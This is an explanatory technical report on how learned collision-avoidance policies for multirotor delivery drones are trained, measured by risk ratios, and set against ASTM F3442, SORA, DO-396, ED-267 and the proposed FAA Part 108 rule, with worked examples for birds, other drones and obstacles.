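# Assuring learned collision avoidance for multirotor drones among birds, other drones and fixed obstacles

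## The aircraft, the controller and the measures of safety

A multirotor drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, held up by several small propellers. Operators use multirotors to deliver parcels, inspect power lines and film from above, mostly within about a hundred metres of the ground. At that height they must avoid birds, other drones, an occasional low-flying helicopter, and obstacles such as trees, masts, cranes and wires. In aviation, detect and avoid (DAA) means finding a hazard in the air, deciding that it matters and manoeuvring away from it.

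Engineers have usually written the rules for avoidance manoeuvres by hand. Many research groups now train a neural network to select the manoeuvre instead, by having a simulated drone fly and crash repeatedly. The trained network is called a learned policy, meaning a controller that learned in training how to map observations to commands. Nobody can confirm by reading the network that it will turn the drone the right way. Assurance means showing that the drone is nevertheless safe enough for shared airspace.

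### How a multirotor moves

A multirotor's propellers push air down through its body. To hover, the drone keeps its body level and its thrust equal to its weight. To move sideways, it has to tilt, so the flight controller speeds up the rotors on one side until part of the thrust points sideways. A drone that holds its height while tilted at an angle θ accelerates horizontally at g tan θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². Braking works the same way, with the body tilted back. Every swerve therefore starts with a rotation, during which the drone still flies very nearly along its old path.

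Unlike an aeroplane, a multirotor can stop in the air, which helps it avoid a mast but is less useful against an object that keeps approaching. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of speed changes as an avoidance manoeuvre for quadrotors and similar aircraft. The studies found limited benefit in the last moments before a collision, and possibly more when the conflict is further off.

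A running example will keep the numbers connected. It is a delivery multirotor that nobody has built, and all its figures are assumed:

| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 15 m/s |
| Largest tilt | 30° |
| Distance at which it detects a bird-sized object | 30 m |
| Time to sense and decide | 0.2 s |
| Further time to reach the tilt | 0.2 s |

At full tilt, this drone accelerates sideways at about 5.7 m/s². It covers 30 m in two seconds, including the first 6 m before it reaches full tilt.

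### From sensor to rotor

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) simulates how Amazon Prime Air's MK30 delivery drone detects and avoids objects. Ten times per simulated second, a model of the onboard detector may report a point in space where it has found an object. A tracker combines these reports into a track, an estimate of the object's position and velocity. The software then projects the track forward in a straight line at constant speed, calculates how close the object will pass, and classifies it as a threat or not. If it is a threat, a policy chooses a direction to move in, and the flight controller flies the manoeuvre. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023) names three functions in this chain: detect, alert and avoid.

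Sensing errors carry through the tracker to the controller. A camera measures an object's direction accurately but its distance poorly, while a Doppler radar, as Callari and colleagues note, ordinarily does the reverse. In *OmniRisk* (2026), researchers threw a tennis ball, a foam basketball and a plush toy at a quadrotor flying a learned policy. The foam ball reflected the sensor's signal weakly, so the tracker confirmed it late and sometimes lost it. The policy was the same for all three objects, but these tracking faults made success lowest with the foam ball, at 86% indoors and 82% outdoors.

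A learned policy can replace a small part of this chain or most of it. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy for a small Crazyflie research drone outputs a velocity, and a conventional onboard controller tracks it. The policy in *ClearNav* (2026) works from a depth camera with an 89° field of view, so the network must also detect obstacles. This design needs fewer components and reduces delay, but it gives an engineer fewer separate stages to inspect when the drone turns the wrong way.

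### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

The mathematics behind most of these policies is the Markov decision process, a model of decisions that follow one another under uncertainty. Katz and colleagues list its four parts, and each has a plain meaning for a drone:

- The states are the situations that can arise, for instance the positions and velocities of the drone and a bird.
- The actions are the commands available.
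- The transition model gives the probability of each next state after a given action, and so holds both the physics of the drone and the guesswork about the bird.
- The reward function attaches a number to each step, with large penalties for collisions.

A policy maps states to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

A computer can work out that policy directly if the problem is small enough. The designers of ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, divided the states into a finite grid and computed backwards from the moment of collision. They stored the results in a lookup table for the aircraft to use in flight. Their reward function penalizes a collision heavily and each alert less heavily, so that the system does not alert pilots too often.

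The grid becomes unmanageably large as variables are added, and a depth image has thousands of them. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by replacing the table with a neural network. The drone tries actions in simulation, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to favor actions that led to more reward. For the Crazyflie, the researchers penalized the drone for entering the safety margin around an obstacle or being on course to enter it within half a second, and set a final penalty for crashing or leaving the arena. Engineers normally freeze the network after training, so it does not keep learning in flight.

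Training may produce a policy that incurs penalties if doing so increases its overall return. On the Crazyflie task, a standard training algorithm gave up safety for a higher return despite those penalties, while the researchers' own method kept violations low. Katz and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance is often brittle and needs careful tuning. A reward function expresses what the designers wanted, but only evidence about the trained policy can show whether it achieves that.

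### Three layers of protection

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) divides collision prevention into three layers, which *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA report (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), describes. The first, strategic conflict management, covers the planning of airspace, routes and traffic flow, such as having airliners fly east at odd altitudes and west at even ones. The second, separation provision, keeps aircraft at least a set distance from hazards during the flight. Air traffic controllers do this for some flights, and on others pilots look out of the window and keep "well clear" of each other. The third, collision avoidance, is for when separation has broken down.

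DAA spans the second and third layers. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, notes that under the standards a DAA system is usually expected to keep the aircraft well clear, while "collision avoidance system" refers only to equipment that makes last-moment manoeuvres. A learned policy on the example drone belongs in the third layer, because with two seconds left it is too late to stay well clear. Callari and colleagues likewise place their system in a "last resort" layer. Their sensors have a longer range, somewhat under a kilometre, but this still leaves only seconds to decide, whereas the systems on crewed aircraft operate mostly over the final minute.

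ICAO does not count collision avoidance towards the calculated level of safety for separation, so an operator cannot use a good avoidance policy to justify poor separation.

The layers protect better against some low-altitude hazards than others. Route planning deals with mapped obstacles such as masts, so only an unmapped crane or wire should reach the third layer. Other drones may share their flight plans and broadcast their positions, but birds do neither, and no controller keeps them away from other traffic. An operator can avoid a known colony or a migration season, but the avoidance policy is almost the only protection against a single gull that appears anyway.

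### Encounters, near misses and the risk ratio

The ownship is the drone that must avoid collisions. An intruder is a moving object that the ownship may collide with, though ASTM uses the word only for crewed aircraft. An encounter is a period when the ownship and an intruder or obstacle are close enough to require a decision. The closest point of approach is the moment in an encounter when the ownship is nearest to the intruder or obstacle.

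If both fly straight at constant speed, that moment follows from two vectors. Let r be the position of the hazard relative to the drone and v its relative velocity. The time to the closest point of approach is then

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that time is the length of r + vt. Suppose a gull hangs still on the wind, 24 m ahead of the example drone and 3 m to the right. The drone will pass it in 24/15 = 1.6 seconds, at a distance of 3 m. Whether 3 m is enough depends on the size of both bodies and on how far wrong the track may be.

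Aviation safety studies usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because actual collisions are so rare. An NMAC occurs when one aircraft enters a defined volume around another, which for crewed aircraft extends 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. This definition lets simulators treat aircraft as points, but it is only loosely connected to real harm. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces the dimensions to distances that pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses in 1968, and questions their use for drones a metre across. They would be useless for birds, because anything within 30 m of the example drone is already inside the volume, and every bird would count as a near miss before the drone had detected it.

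Well clear means staying outside a larger volume around another aircraft, so that neither aircraft needs a last-moment manoeuvre. ICAO describes this only in words, but the standards quantify it. Those definitions are still changing. ASTM's 2025 edition of the same specification has replaced the 2023 one, and *Revision of F3442-25*, ASTM's work item for the next edition, already includes planned guidance on "new probabilistic definitions" of losing well clear.

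The main measure of an avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(bad outcome, given an encounter, with the system) / P(bad outcome, given an encounter, without it)

The bad outcome may be a collision, an NMAC or a loss of well clear. A ratio of 1 means that the system achieves nothing, and lower is better. To estimate it, engineers simulate each encounter twice, once with the system switched off and once with it on. For the better of their two policies, Callari and colleagues report:

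- Without a manoeuvre: 980 collisions in 10,000 encounters, a probability of 0.0980.
- With the policy: 34 collisions in the same 10,000, a probability of 0.0034, and so a risk ratio of 34/980, or 3.5%.

For scale, Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, the collision avoidance system airliners carry today, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. That is a risk ratio of roughly 12%, though the encounters were quite different from those considered here.

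Of the 34 collisions, 25 are unresolved, meaning that the drone would have collided anyway and the manoeuvre failed to prevent it. The other nine are induced, meaning that they would not have happened had the system done nothing. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of how well aircraft avoid each other by sight, reports the two kinds as separate ratios because some induced collisions are to be expected, but a large number may mean that the logic itself creates a hazard. For the Amazon policy, the figures are 2.6% unresolved and 0.9% induced.

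ASTM's risk ratio measures the whole system from the start of an encounter, so it includes collisions that happen because the camera missed a bird as well as those caused by a bad turn. Testing a policy with perfect knowledge of every position does not measure this ratio. The ratio is also relative to the probability that an encounter ends in a collision when the drone does nothing. Multiplying the ratio by that probability and by the number of encounters per hour gives collisions per flight hour. A drone with a low ratio can therefore still hit many gulls if it works beside a colony, where encounters are frequent.

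### What counts as evidence

Assurance means giving evidence for a stated claim under stated conditions. A testable claim would be that the example drone, cruising at no more than 15 m/s in daylight and light wind, collides in at most a stated fraction of the bird encounters in which it would otherwise have collided. "The policy avoids birds" is too vague to test. The conditions in a testable claim make up the operational design domain. The claim does not apply outside that domain, even if the drone flies well there.

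Papers on learned flight mostly report a success rate, the share of flights that reach the goal without a crash. Many of these rates are high, but they vary widely with the conditions. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) reports almost 99% success in simulation at about 6 m/s among 100 obstacles, with a marked drop above 8 m/s among 300. The ClearNav policy succeeded in 97.1% of flights through static scenes it had not met in training, but in 87.5% of 24 flights where some obstacles crossed the scene. The policy in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) never failed in the two easier static environments, but it completed only 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, mostly because the obstacles came from where its sensor could not see. A single headline figure from any of these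 papers would mislead an aviation authority, even if the figure is correct.

A success rate also has no baseline. In the Amazon simulations, a drone that did nothing would have succeeded in 90.2% of encounters, because most of the intruders would have missed it anyway. The better policy raised that to 99.7%, a modest-looking gain that removed 96% of the collisions. A reader cannot turn a success rate into a risk ratio without knowing how often straight flight would have ended in a crash.

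The real-world success rates also come from very few flights. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports rates of 100%, 83% and 67% in three arenas, based on five successes in five flights, five in six and four in six. The policy with the 64% rate also completed all ten of its real flights against an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. Ten successes in ten flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. None of this is a fault in research meant to show that a method works, but Riedel reasonably complains that many DAA papers introduce new algorithms without any evidence that they lower the risk ratio.

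Even a proper risk ratio holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. Callari and colleagues let their drone move up to 30 m off its route in any direction, and a policy that mostly climbs or descends had a risk ratio of 3.5%, compared with 8.3% for a second policy. When they halved the vertical limit to 15 m, the ratios rose to 12.7% and 8.8%, so the second policy became the safer one.

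## Which rules and standards apply, and which hazards they leave out

To claim that an avoidance policy is safe enough, an applicant must compare its risk ratio with a limit. Standards bodies have set such limits for encounters with crewed aircraft, but not with birds, other small drones or masts.

Operators must obey the rules that aviation authorities write. Industry standards give technical detail on how to satisfy those rules. The main bodies that write standards for detect and avoid (DAA) are ASTM International, the American body RTCA and the European body EUROCAE. Riedel points out that their standards are voluntary but that complying with them makes certification much easier, so applicants commonly follow an existing standard or help define a new one.

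Suppose an operator wants to fly the example drone 60 m above a suburb, out of its pilot's sight, and lower parcels into gardens.

### ASTM F3442 covers crewed aircraft only

ASTM F3442 is the main performance standard for a drone of this size. Its 2023 edition applies to drones up to 25 ft (7.6 m) across that fly slower than 100 knots, and the example drone cruises at about 29 knots. The standard is meant for low altitudes where crewed aircraft are infrequent and air traffic control does not separate the drone from them. It prescribes no particular sensor or algorithm, so it does not rule out a neural network.

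The scope clause of ASTM F3442 restricts the standard to avoiding crewed aircraft. The standard leaves other drones, terrain and obstacles to "future efforts" and sets no requirements for birds or weather, although it lists all of these as possible dangers to a drone in flight. Its definition of a false alert includes any incorrect alert from a "non-aircraft track", so an alert for a gull could count as false. This gives an engineer who tunes a system only for F3442 a reason to filter birds out.

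For crewed aircraft the limits depend on whether the intruder has ADS-B Out, equipment that continually broadcasts an aircraft's position:

| Crewed intruder | Highest NMAC risk ratio | Highest loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| With ADS-B Out | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Non-cooperative, or with a transponder only | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The well-clear ratio is meant to ensure some of the protection comes early. Without it, a system that always swerved at the last moment could pass.

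A short-range policy cannot meet these limits by itself. The well-clear boundary is 2,000 ft (610 m) away horizontally, so the example drone would have to detect a helicopter beyond that distance and start moving before the helicopter crossed the boundary. The drone's sensor detects a bird at 30 m. Even if it detects a helicopter at several times that range, the operator will need a second, longer-range source of information about crewed traffic.

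ASTM took the ratios from work by an ICAO panel on remotely piloted aircraft and applied them to a smaller well-clear boundary, reasoning that small drones and their intruders close on each other more slowly and that a near miss with a small drone is less likely to be an actual collision. An applicant can't determine the right ratio for a bird from either reason.

The ratios cover the whole system, but only while it is in working order. They exclude failures such as a dead sensor, a lost radio link or corrupted software. ASTM limits failures separately, for two classes of equipment:

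| Event | Class 1, for low-risk airspace | Class 2, for medium-risk airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the DAA function | Fewer than 1 per 100 flight hours | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 |
| Hazardously misleading information | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 | Fewer than 1 per 10,000 |

Misleading information has the stricter limit because a system that malfunctions without warning is more dangerous than one that has visibly stopped. ASTM follows FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, which treats such a malfunction as one category more severe. This makes the permitted rate ten times lower.

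These figures are lenient. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly five hours a day could lose the function almost five times a day and still satisfy Class 1. Even so, these losses would add little to the overall risk. If each lasts half an hour, the function is unavailable for 0.5% of flight time, which raises a risk ratio of 0.30 only to 0.3035, assuming encounters are no more frequent during outages. Nearly all the near misses that F3442 permits would therefore happen while the system was working as designed.

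ASTM attributes hazardously misleading information to undetected faults in software or hardware. A learned policy may turn the drone towards a helicopter without any such fault, since the computer may be running the trained network exactly as the engineers stored it. The bad turn then affects only the risk ratio, and only if the simulated encounters include a situation that provokes it. ASTM requires the encounters to represent the speeds, climb rates and geometries of the airspace in question, and the applicant to restrict the use of the equipment wherever the encounter set falls short. Unless the authority also applies one of the newer standards for machine-learned components, it must rely on that requirement for much of the assurance that fault analysis provides for conventional software.

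All these figures come from the superseded 2023 edition, so an applicant should check the limits and exclusions against the edition the authority accepts.

### Air-risk classes in SORA

The class of equipment depends on where the drone flies. Many countries, including those of the EU, use a framework from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, to classify drone operations as open, specific or certified. Operators in the specific category must carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The 2023 edition of F3442 refers to SORA version 2.0, and JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024.

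SORA assigns the airspace an air-risk class from ARC-a, the lowest, to ARC-d. Riedel explains that the operator needs some form of DAA from ARC-b upwards, and that the demands in ARC-d are comparable to those on certified drones. In ARC-b and ARC-c, people can do the detecting if they meet the performance requirements, though this becomes harder as the operation gets more complex.

F3442 uses four similar levels. In ASTM's examples, taken from SORA, uncontrolled airspace below 500 ft is low-risk over rural land away from aerodromes and medium-risk over urban areas. ASTM's definition of "urban" includes suburbs and residential areas, so the example drone would need Class 2 equipment for its deliveries, although Class 1 might be enough over farmland. If the local airspace authority has made its own assessment, that takes precedence.

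An applicant cannot copy a risk ratio directly from one scheme to the other, because JARUS sets its ratios for the total system, including failures, while the ratios in F3442 exclude failures. Riedel also found that the standards seldom state which air-risk class they suit, so the applicant has to work that out from the altitudes, weights and dimensions each standard covers.

At the lowest level of air risk, the authority may not require a DAA system. There is almost no crewed traffic, so the probability in the denominator of the risk ratio is close to zero and the ratio is of little use. Omitting the requirement is reasonable for crewed aircraft, but the air risk class doesn't measure any other hazard. A drone inspecting a power line from 10 m away may be where no helicopter would fly, with wires in front of it and birds nesting on the pylon. There can therefore be no formal requirement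 for avoidance where this drone is most likely to hit something.

### DO-396 and ED-267

Two other standards cover somewhat more than crewed aircraft. RTCA's DO-396 sets minimum performance requirements for ACAS sXu, the small-drone member of the ACAS X family. ASTM describes ACAS sXu as the intended reference architecture for F3442, so the two standards complement each other.

DO-396, the standard for ACAS sXu, makes avoidance between drones optional, so an operator who relies on it needs to know whether the version on board includes it. ACAS sXu can also represent an obstacle such as a mast as stationary traffic, but only to inform the remote pilot or the drone's software. Another function has to steer around the obstacle. A learned policy that performed as well as ACAS sXu would still not comply with DO-396, because the standard covers only that system, but ACAS sXu would make a useful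 baseline for comparison.

Drones also lack shared information for avoiding one another. ASTM assumes that drones within its size limit carry neither a transponder nor ADS-B Out, which makes them non-cooperative to crewed aircraft. They are equally hard for other drones to detect unless they use another broadcast, such as Remote ID, which transmits a drone's identity and position over a short range. The EU's rules for U-space, a set of designated zones with traffic services for drones, set special requirements for DAA, but when Riedel reviewed the field in early 2025, there was no standard or guideline for meeting them.

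EUROCAE's ED-267 comes closest to the example drone's surroundings. It describes DAA for flights at very low level and the environment they operate in, including hazards such as wildlife and fixed obstacles. Engineers would normally use such a description as the starting point for an equipment standard, but as of 2025 no equipment standard was based on it. An applicant can cite ED-267 as a reason to include gulls in the hazard analysis, but has to find a limit for them elsewhere.

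### The proposed US rule, Part 108

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a standing set of rules for American operators who now fly drones beyond visual line of sight on a waiver. It would cover flights up to 400 ft above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (600 kg), according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Manufacturers would develop and test their aircraft to meet consensus standards, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. If the FAA accepted F3442 as one of these standards, the rule might also set no requirements for the hazards that F3442 leaves out.

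In January 2026 the agency summarized the avoidance clauses in a notice, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). The drone would have the right of way over crewed aircraft by default, which reverses the usual arrangement. It would have to give way if the crewed aircraft:

- broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device,
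- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports,
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The duty to detect aircraft that do not broadcast is narrower and would apply only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Over a suburb outside those areas, the example drone could satisfy the detection clauses with a radio receiver and no camera. The clauses would therefore give its operator no reason to install a learned policy that works from images, and no measure of how well one performs.

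The two sets of conditions do not quite match, because at a rural heliport the drone would have to yield to a helicopter that it need not be able to detect. A separate provision would reduce this problem by requiring drones to avoid airports, heliports and seaplane bases (General Aviation News, 2025). But a helicopter without ADS-B Out that lands in a field outside the protected areas would have neither priority nor any assurance that the drone could detect it.

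Pilots' groups objected strongly to the proposal. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the current principle that the less manoeuvrable aircraft has priority, and to require every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to detect other aircraft whether or not they broadcast their position. The proposal would also forbid drones to transmit ADS-B Out. A summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the complaint that this would create a "one-way visibility gap", because drones could receive a crewed aircraft's position but its equipment could not detect them.

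Flight close to structures is also disputed. A drone within 400 ft of a structure could climb to 400 ft above the structure's top, because the FAA considers that crewed aircraft cannot operate safely so close. Vertical Aviation International (VAI), which represents helicopter operators, replied that many of its members do most of their flying at low altitude (VAI, *Part 108*). AOPA (2025) called the FAA's assumption of low collision risk near structures "demonstrably inaccurate". Even if the FAA is right about helicopters, a drone that stays near a tower to avoid them flies closer to guy wires and roosting birds.

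The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half of them discussed right of way. Some commenters argued that meeting the detection requirements would take prohibitively expensive technology of unproven value. The agency reopened the comment period for two weeks, until February 11, 2026, and asked seven questions about devices or methods that make crewed aircraft electronically detectable. None of the questions is about birds, obstacles or other drones.

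According to Ambrose in *Rulemaking Watch*, at least one large operator, Amazon Prime Air, wants detect-and-avoid (DAA) systems on all Part 108 drones, partly to deal with birds, kites and unexpected obstacles. Wing, a competing delivery company, opposes requiring drones to detect non-cooperative aircraft. Both have a commercial interest, since Amazon has already developed an onboard system and a mandate would impose costs on companies that rely on other methods. But Amazon's argument about birds does not depend on that interest, because requiring crewed aircraft to broadcast would not help drones detect birds.

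The proposal relies on traffic-management services to keep drones apart from each other. Companies would provide these services under a companion rule, Part 146. The Experimental Aircraft Association, in an analysis quoted by General Aviation News, considers such services effective between two drones but notes that they are "strictly a drone-to-drone service". They would not help against a drone whose operator does not take part, or one that has drifted off its planned route.

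The FAA's Part 108 rule is still not final. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of December 7, 2026, and the next day the text was still under White House review, where it had been since July 10 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Encounters between crewed and uncrewed aircraft are the only kind with numerical limits, and the United States does not yet have a settled plan for them.

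### Hazards without a limit

Set against the hazards that the example drone will meet, the documents look like this:

| Hazard | Limit in F3442 (2023) | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft with ADS-B Out | NMAC ratio 0.18, well-clear ratio 0.40 | Part 108 proposal: the drone must yield |
| Crewed aircraft without ADS-B Out | NMAC ratio 0.30, well-clear ratio 0.50 | Part 108 proposal: the drone must detect them in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas |
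| Other drones | None | DO-396: optional avoidance. Part 108 proposal: traffic-management services |
| Birds | None | ED-267: listed as a hazard, with no equipment standard as of 2025 |
| Masts, cranes and wires | None | DO-396: awareness only. ED-267: listed as a hazard, with no equipment standard as of 2025 |

Applying ASTM's 0.30 limit for non-cooperative aircraft to birds would be hard to defend, because ASTM wrote its limits for places where encounters are infrequent, and a drone may meet birds on every flight. A better starting point is the harm a collision would do. A small drone carries nobody, so if a gull hits it, the main danger is that it may fall on people.

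The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is

D = E × P × R × F × H

where E is the number of bird encounters per flight hour, P is the probability that an encounter ends in a collision if the drone does nothing, R is the risk ratio, F is the probability that a collision brings the drone down, and H is the probability that the falling drone kills somebody. Once the operator and the authority have agreed on an acceptable D, they can solve for R.

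All the figures in this example are assumptions. The drone has one bird encounter in ten flight hours (E = 0.1), one in ten of these would end in a collision without avoidance (P = 0.1), and half the collisions bring the drone down (F = 0.5). In the suburb, 200 people per square kilometre are outdoors, the drone hits anyone within an area of 5 m² where it lands, and every hit is fatal. H is therefore 200 × 5 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. With no avoidance system (R = 1), D is five deaths per million flight hours. If the authority accepts half a death per million flight hours from bird strikes, the policy's risk ratio must be 0.10 or lower. The borrowed ratio of 0.30 would allow three times as many deaths as the authority accepts.

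The answer changes with the number of people below:

| People outdoors per km² | Deaths per million flight hours without avoidance | Highest acceptable risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 (no avoidance needed) |
| 200 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.01 |

Amazon's better policy achieved a bird risk ratio of 3.5% in its own simulated encounters. That ratio would be good enough for the suburb but not for a busy town centre. The operator could also reduce the risk by changing the route. The Part 108 proposal would ban flights over open-air assemblies, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. This ban would remove some of the worst cases.

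The bird encounter rate is probably the weakest figure in this calculation. If the true rate beside a gull colony is ten times the assumed one, the acceptable risk ratio falls to a tenth. An applicant should therefore state the encounter rate as part of the operational design domain and check it in service. The calculation also leaves out injuries, road accidents and harm to the bird. An authority concerned about a protected species might want a stricter limit than human safety requires.

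The same method works for encounters with another drone, except that both aircraft may fall. If they are equally dangerous, the expected number of deaths per collision doubles, so the acceptable risk ratio halves for the same encounter rate and accepted number of deaths.

A risk ratio is less useful for masts and wires. A drone that heads for a mast and does nothing will nearly always hit it, so the risk depends mostly on how often the planned route leads to an obstacle missing from the map. A direct limit on collisions per flight hour is easier to justify. If the accepted level is again half a death per million flight hours, and every such collision brings the drone down over the suburb, the limit would be one collision per 2,000 flight hours. Most operators would want far fewer collisions than that to protect their drones and parcels, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a severed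 power line could do to people.

Separate limits for each hazard do not determine what the drone should do when it meets two hazards at once. Turning away from a gull can take the drone towards a construction crane or into the path of a helicopter. ASTM F3442 does not cover integrating detect-and-avoid systems with terrain avoidance or with geofencing, the software that keeps a drone inside its permitted area. The applicant therefore has to decide which hazard takes priority and test encounters with more than one hazard.

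## Setting the separation margin for each hazard

Engineers have to set a separation margin for each hazard before they can train or test an avoidance policy. The margin is the smallest distance the drone must keep from the hazard, after allowing for the size of both bodies and for errors in sensing and control. An ordinary tracking error can cause a collision if the margin is too small, while too large a margin makes the drone swerve away from birds that would have missed it and prevents it from flying down a street.

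The separation margin has to depend on the hazard. The example drone should stay hundreds of metres from a helicopter, which approaches fast and has people on board, but a drone that inspects power lines has to work about 10 m from the wires.

### The volumes in the standards

Aviation standards mostly define separation by a cylinder around an aircraft. Another aircraft breaches the cylinder only when it is within both the horizontal and vertical limits at the same time.

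| Volume | Between | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | A crewed aircraft and any other aircraft | 500 ft (152 m) | 100 ft (30 m) |
| Well clear, in F3442 | A small drone and a crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) above or below |
| Drone-to-drone NMAC, in DO-396 | Two small drones | 50 ft (15 m) | 15 ft (4.6 m) |

*Demonstrating an Equivalent Level of Safety for sUAS in Shielded Environments* (Edmonds, 2021) correctly gives the vertical well-clear limit as 250 ft. At least one electronic copy of ASTM's 2023 edition shows it as "6250 ft" because the plus-or-minus sign has turned into a 6.

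None of these volumes was meant for a gull or a mast, so for those an engineer has to build a margin from scratch.

### How a volume follows from collision risk

Engineers size a near mid-air collision (NMAC) volume by asking how often a near miss would be a collision. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, does this for pairs of drones up to 25 ft (7.6 m) across and 12 ft high. It keeps aviation's old assumption that at most about one near miss in ten is a collision, and randomly samples drone sizes and miss distances to find the smallest cylinder that satisfies it. It also requires the radius to be at least the sum of the two drones' widths, which gives 50 ft. A cylinder with a 50 ft radius and a 15 ft height met the 10% limit when small drones were the most common. If large drones dominated the airspace, the radius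 would have to grow to 75 ft or the height to 20 ft.

The result depends heavily on drone size. If miss distances are spread evenly through the cylinder, two drones of the largest size collide in 25/50 × 12/15, or 40%, of near misses. Two of the example drones, each 1.2 m across and an assumed 0.4 m high, collide in about 0.7%. Most of the near misses an authority counts between small delivery drones are therefore harmless.

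The crewed-aircraft volume, a 500 by 100 ft cylinder, would be far worse. Weinert and colleagues simulated about 300,000 drone encounters with no avoidance, and 76.8% breached this cylinder, against 9.1% for the smaller one. They say future work should reassess the one-in-ten assumption, which is a judgement by experts.

Engineers use the same reasoning to set the well-clear distance, which is larger than the NMAC distance. They simulate encounters without avoidance and measure the share of well-clear breaches that become NMACs. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011) made an early proposal of this kind in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*. According to AOPA's *Safe separation defined*, researchers simulated millions of crossings between small drones and crewed aircraft before recommending a separation of 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically.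 They left the airspace around airports for a separate study.

A more protective separation boundary requires earlier detection. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four candidate volumes for avoiding crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. For the least protective volume, 6.9% of breaches became near mid-air collisions (NMACs), and the drone had to start its manoeuvre 1.6 nautical miles (3.0 km) away. For the most protective, the share fell to 3.7% and the distance rose to 2.3 nautical miles (4.3 km).

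Simulations without avoidance do not show whether a real system can keep these distances. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, an FAA-sponsored university project, aimed to check the thresholds with the detect-and-avoid system included. Unifly (2026), a traffic-management company that took part, reports that its services could support the existing thresholds where surveillance and communication were good enough. Unifly sells such services and gives no figures for this result.

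Edmonds objects that the 2,000 ft boundary makes no allowance for flying beside a structure, where crewed aircraft do not go. ASTM partly addresses this in a footnote that allows other means of staying well clear near terrain or obstacles if the applicant can justify them.

### A well-clear volume for two drones

*Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid* (Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues) describes an FAA-funded study of how far apart two drones should stay when they use Remote ID to avoid each other. The company Mosaic ATM carried out the study with Virginia Tech and the Wireless Research Center of North Carolina.

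In their simulation, one drone detected another at a set distance and avoided it using DAIDALUS, NASA's reference software for detect and avoid. The team varied the detection distance and the size of the well-clear cylinder, keeping the 50:15 proportions of the drone-to-drone NMAC. They simulated thousands of encounters for each combination, up to 15,000, until the risk ratio settled. These are the risk ratios for a drone-to-drone NMAC:

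| Well-clear radius | Detection at 100 m | Detection at 200 m | Detection at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft (30 m) | 0.354 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| 150 ft (46 m) | 0.548 | 0.161 | 0.043 |
| 200 ft (61 m) | 0.553 | 0.251 | 0.092 |

Earlier detection helps a great deal, but results are, surprisingly, worse with a larger protected volume. There are two likely reasons. A drone with a fixed detection distance has less time to get around a larger cylinder. The team also generated encounters in which the intruder could miss by up to one and a half times the radius and height under test, so a larger cylinder brought in more passes that would have been harmless. If the misses were evenly spread, there were about eight such passes for every near miss at 100 ft and 35 at 200 ft. DAIDALUS sometimes turned a harmless pass into a near miss, commonly by climbing into the intruder's path after ruling out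 a descent towards the ground. Because the rows come from different sets of encounters, they do not show that a small margin is safer in itself.

The team used these results to draw contours of equal risk ratio, so that the FAA could choose an acceptable risk and read off the volume. Using 5% and 10% as example limits, they proposed two cylinders and preferred the smaller. The smaller is 113 by 34 ft (34 by 10 m), for ordinary GPS receivers, and the larger is 167 by 50 ft (51 by 15 m), for cheap ones.

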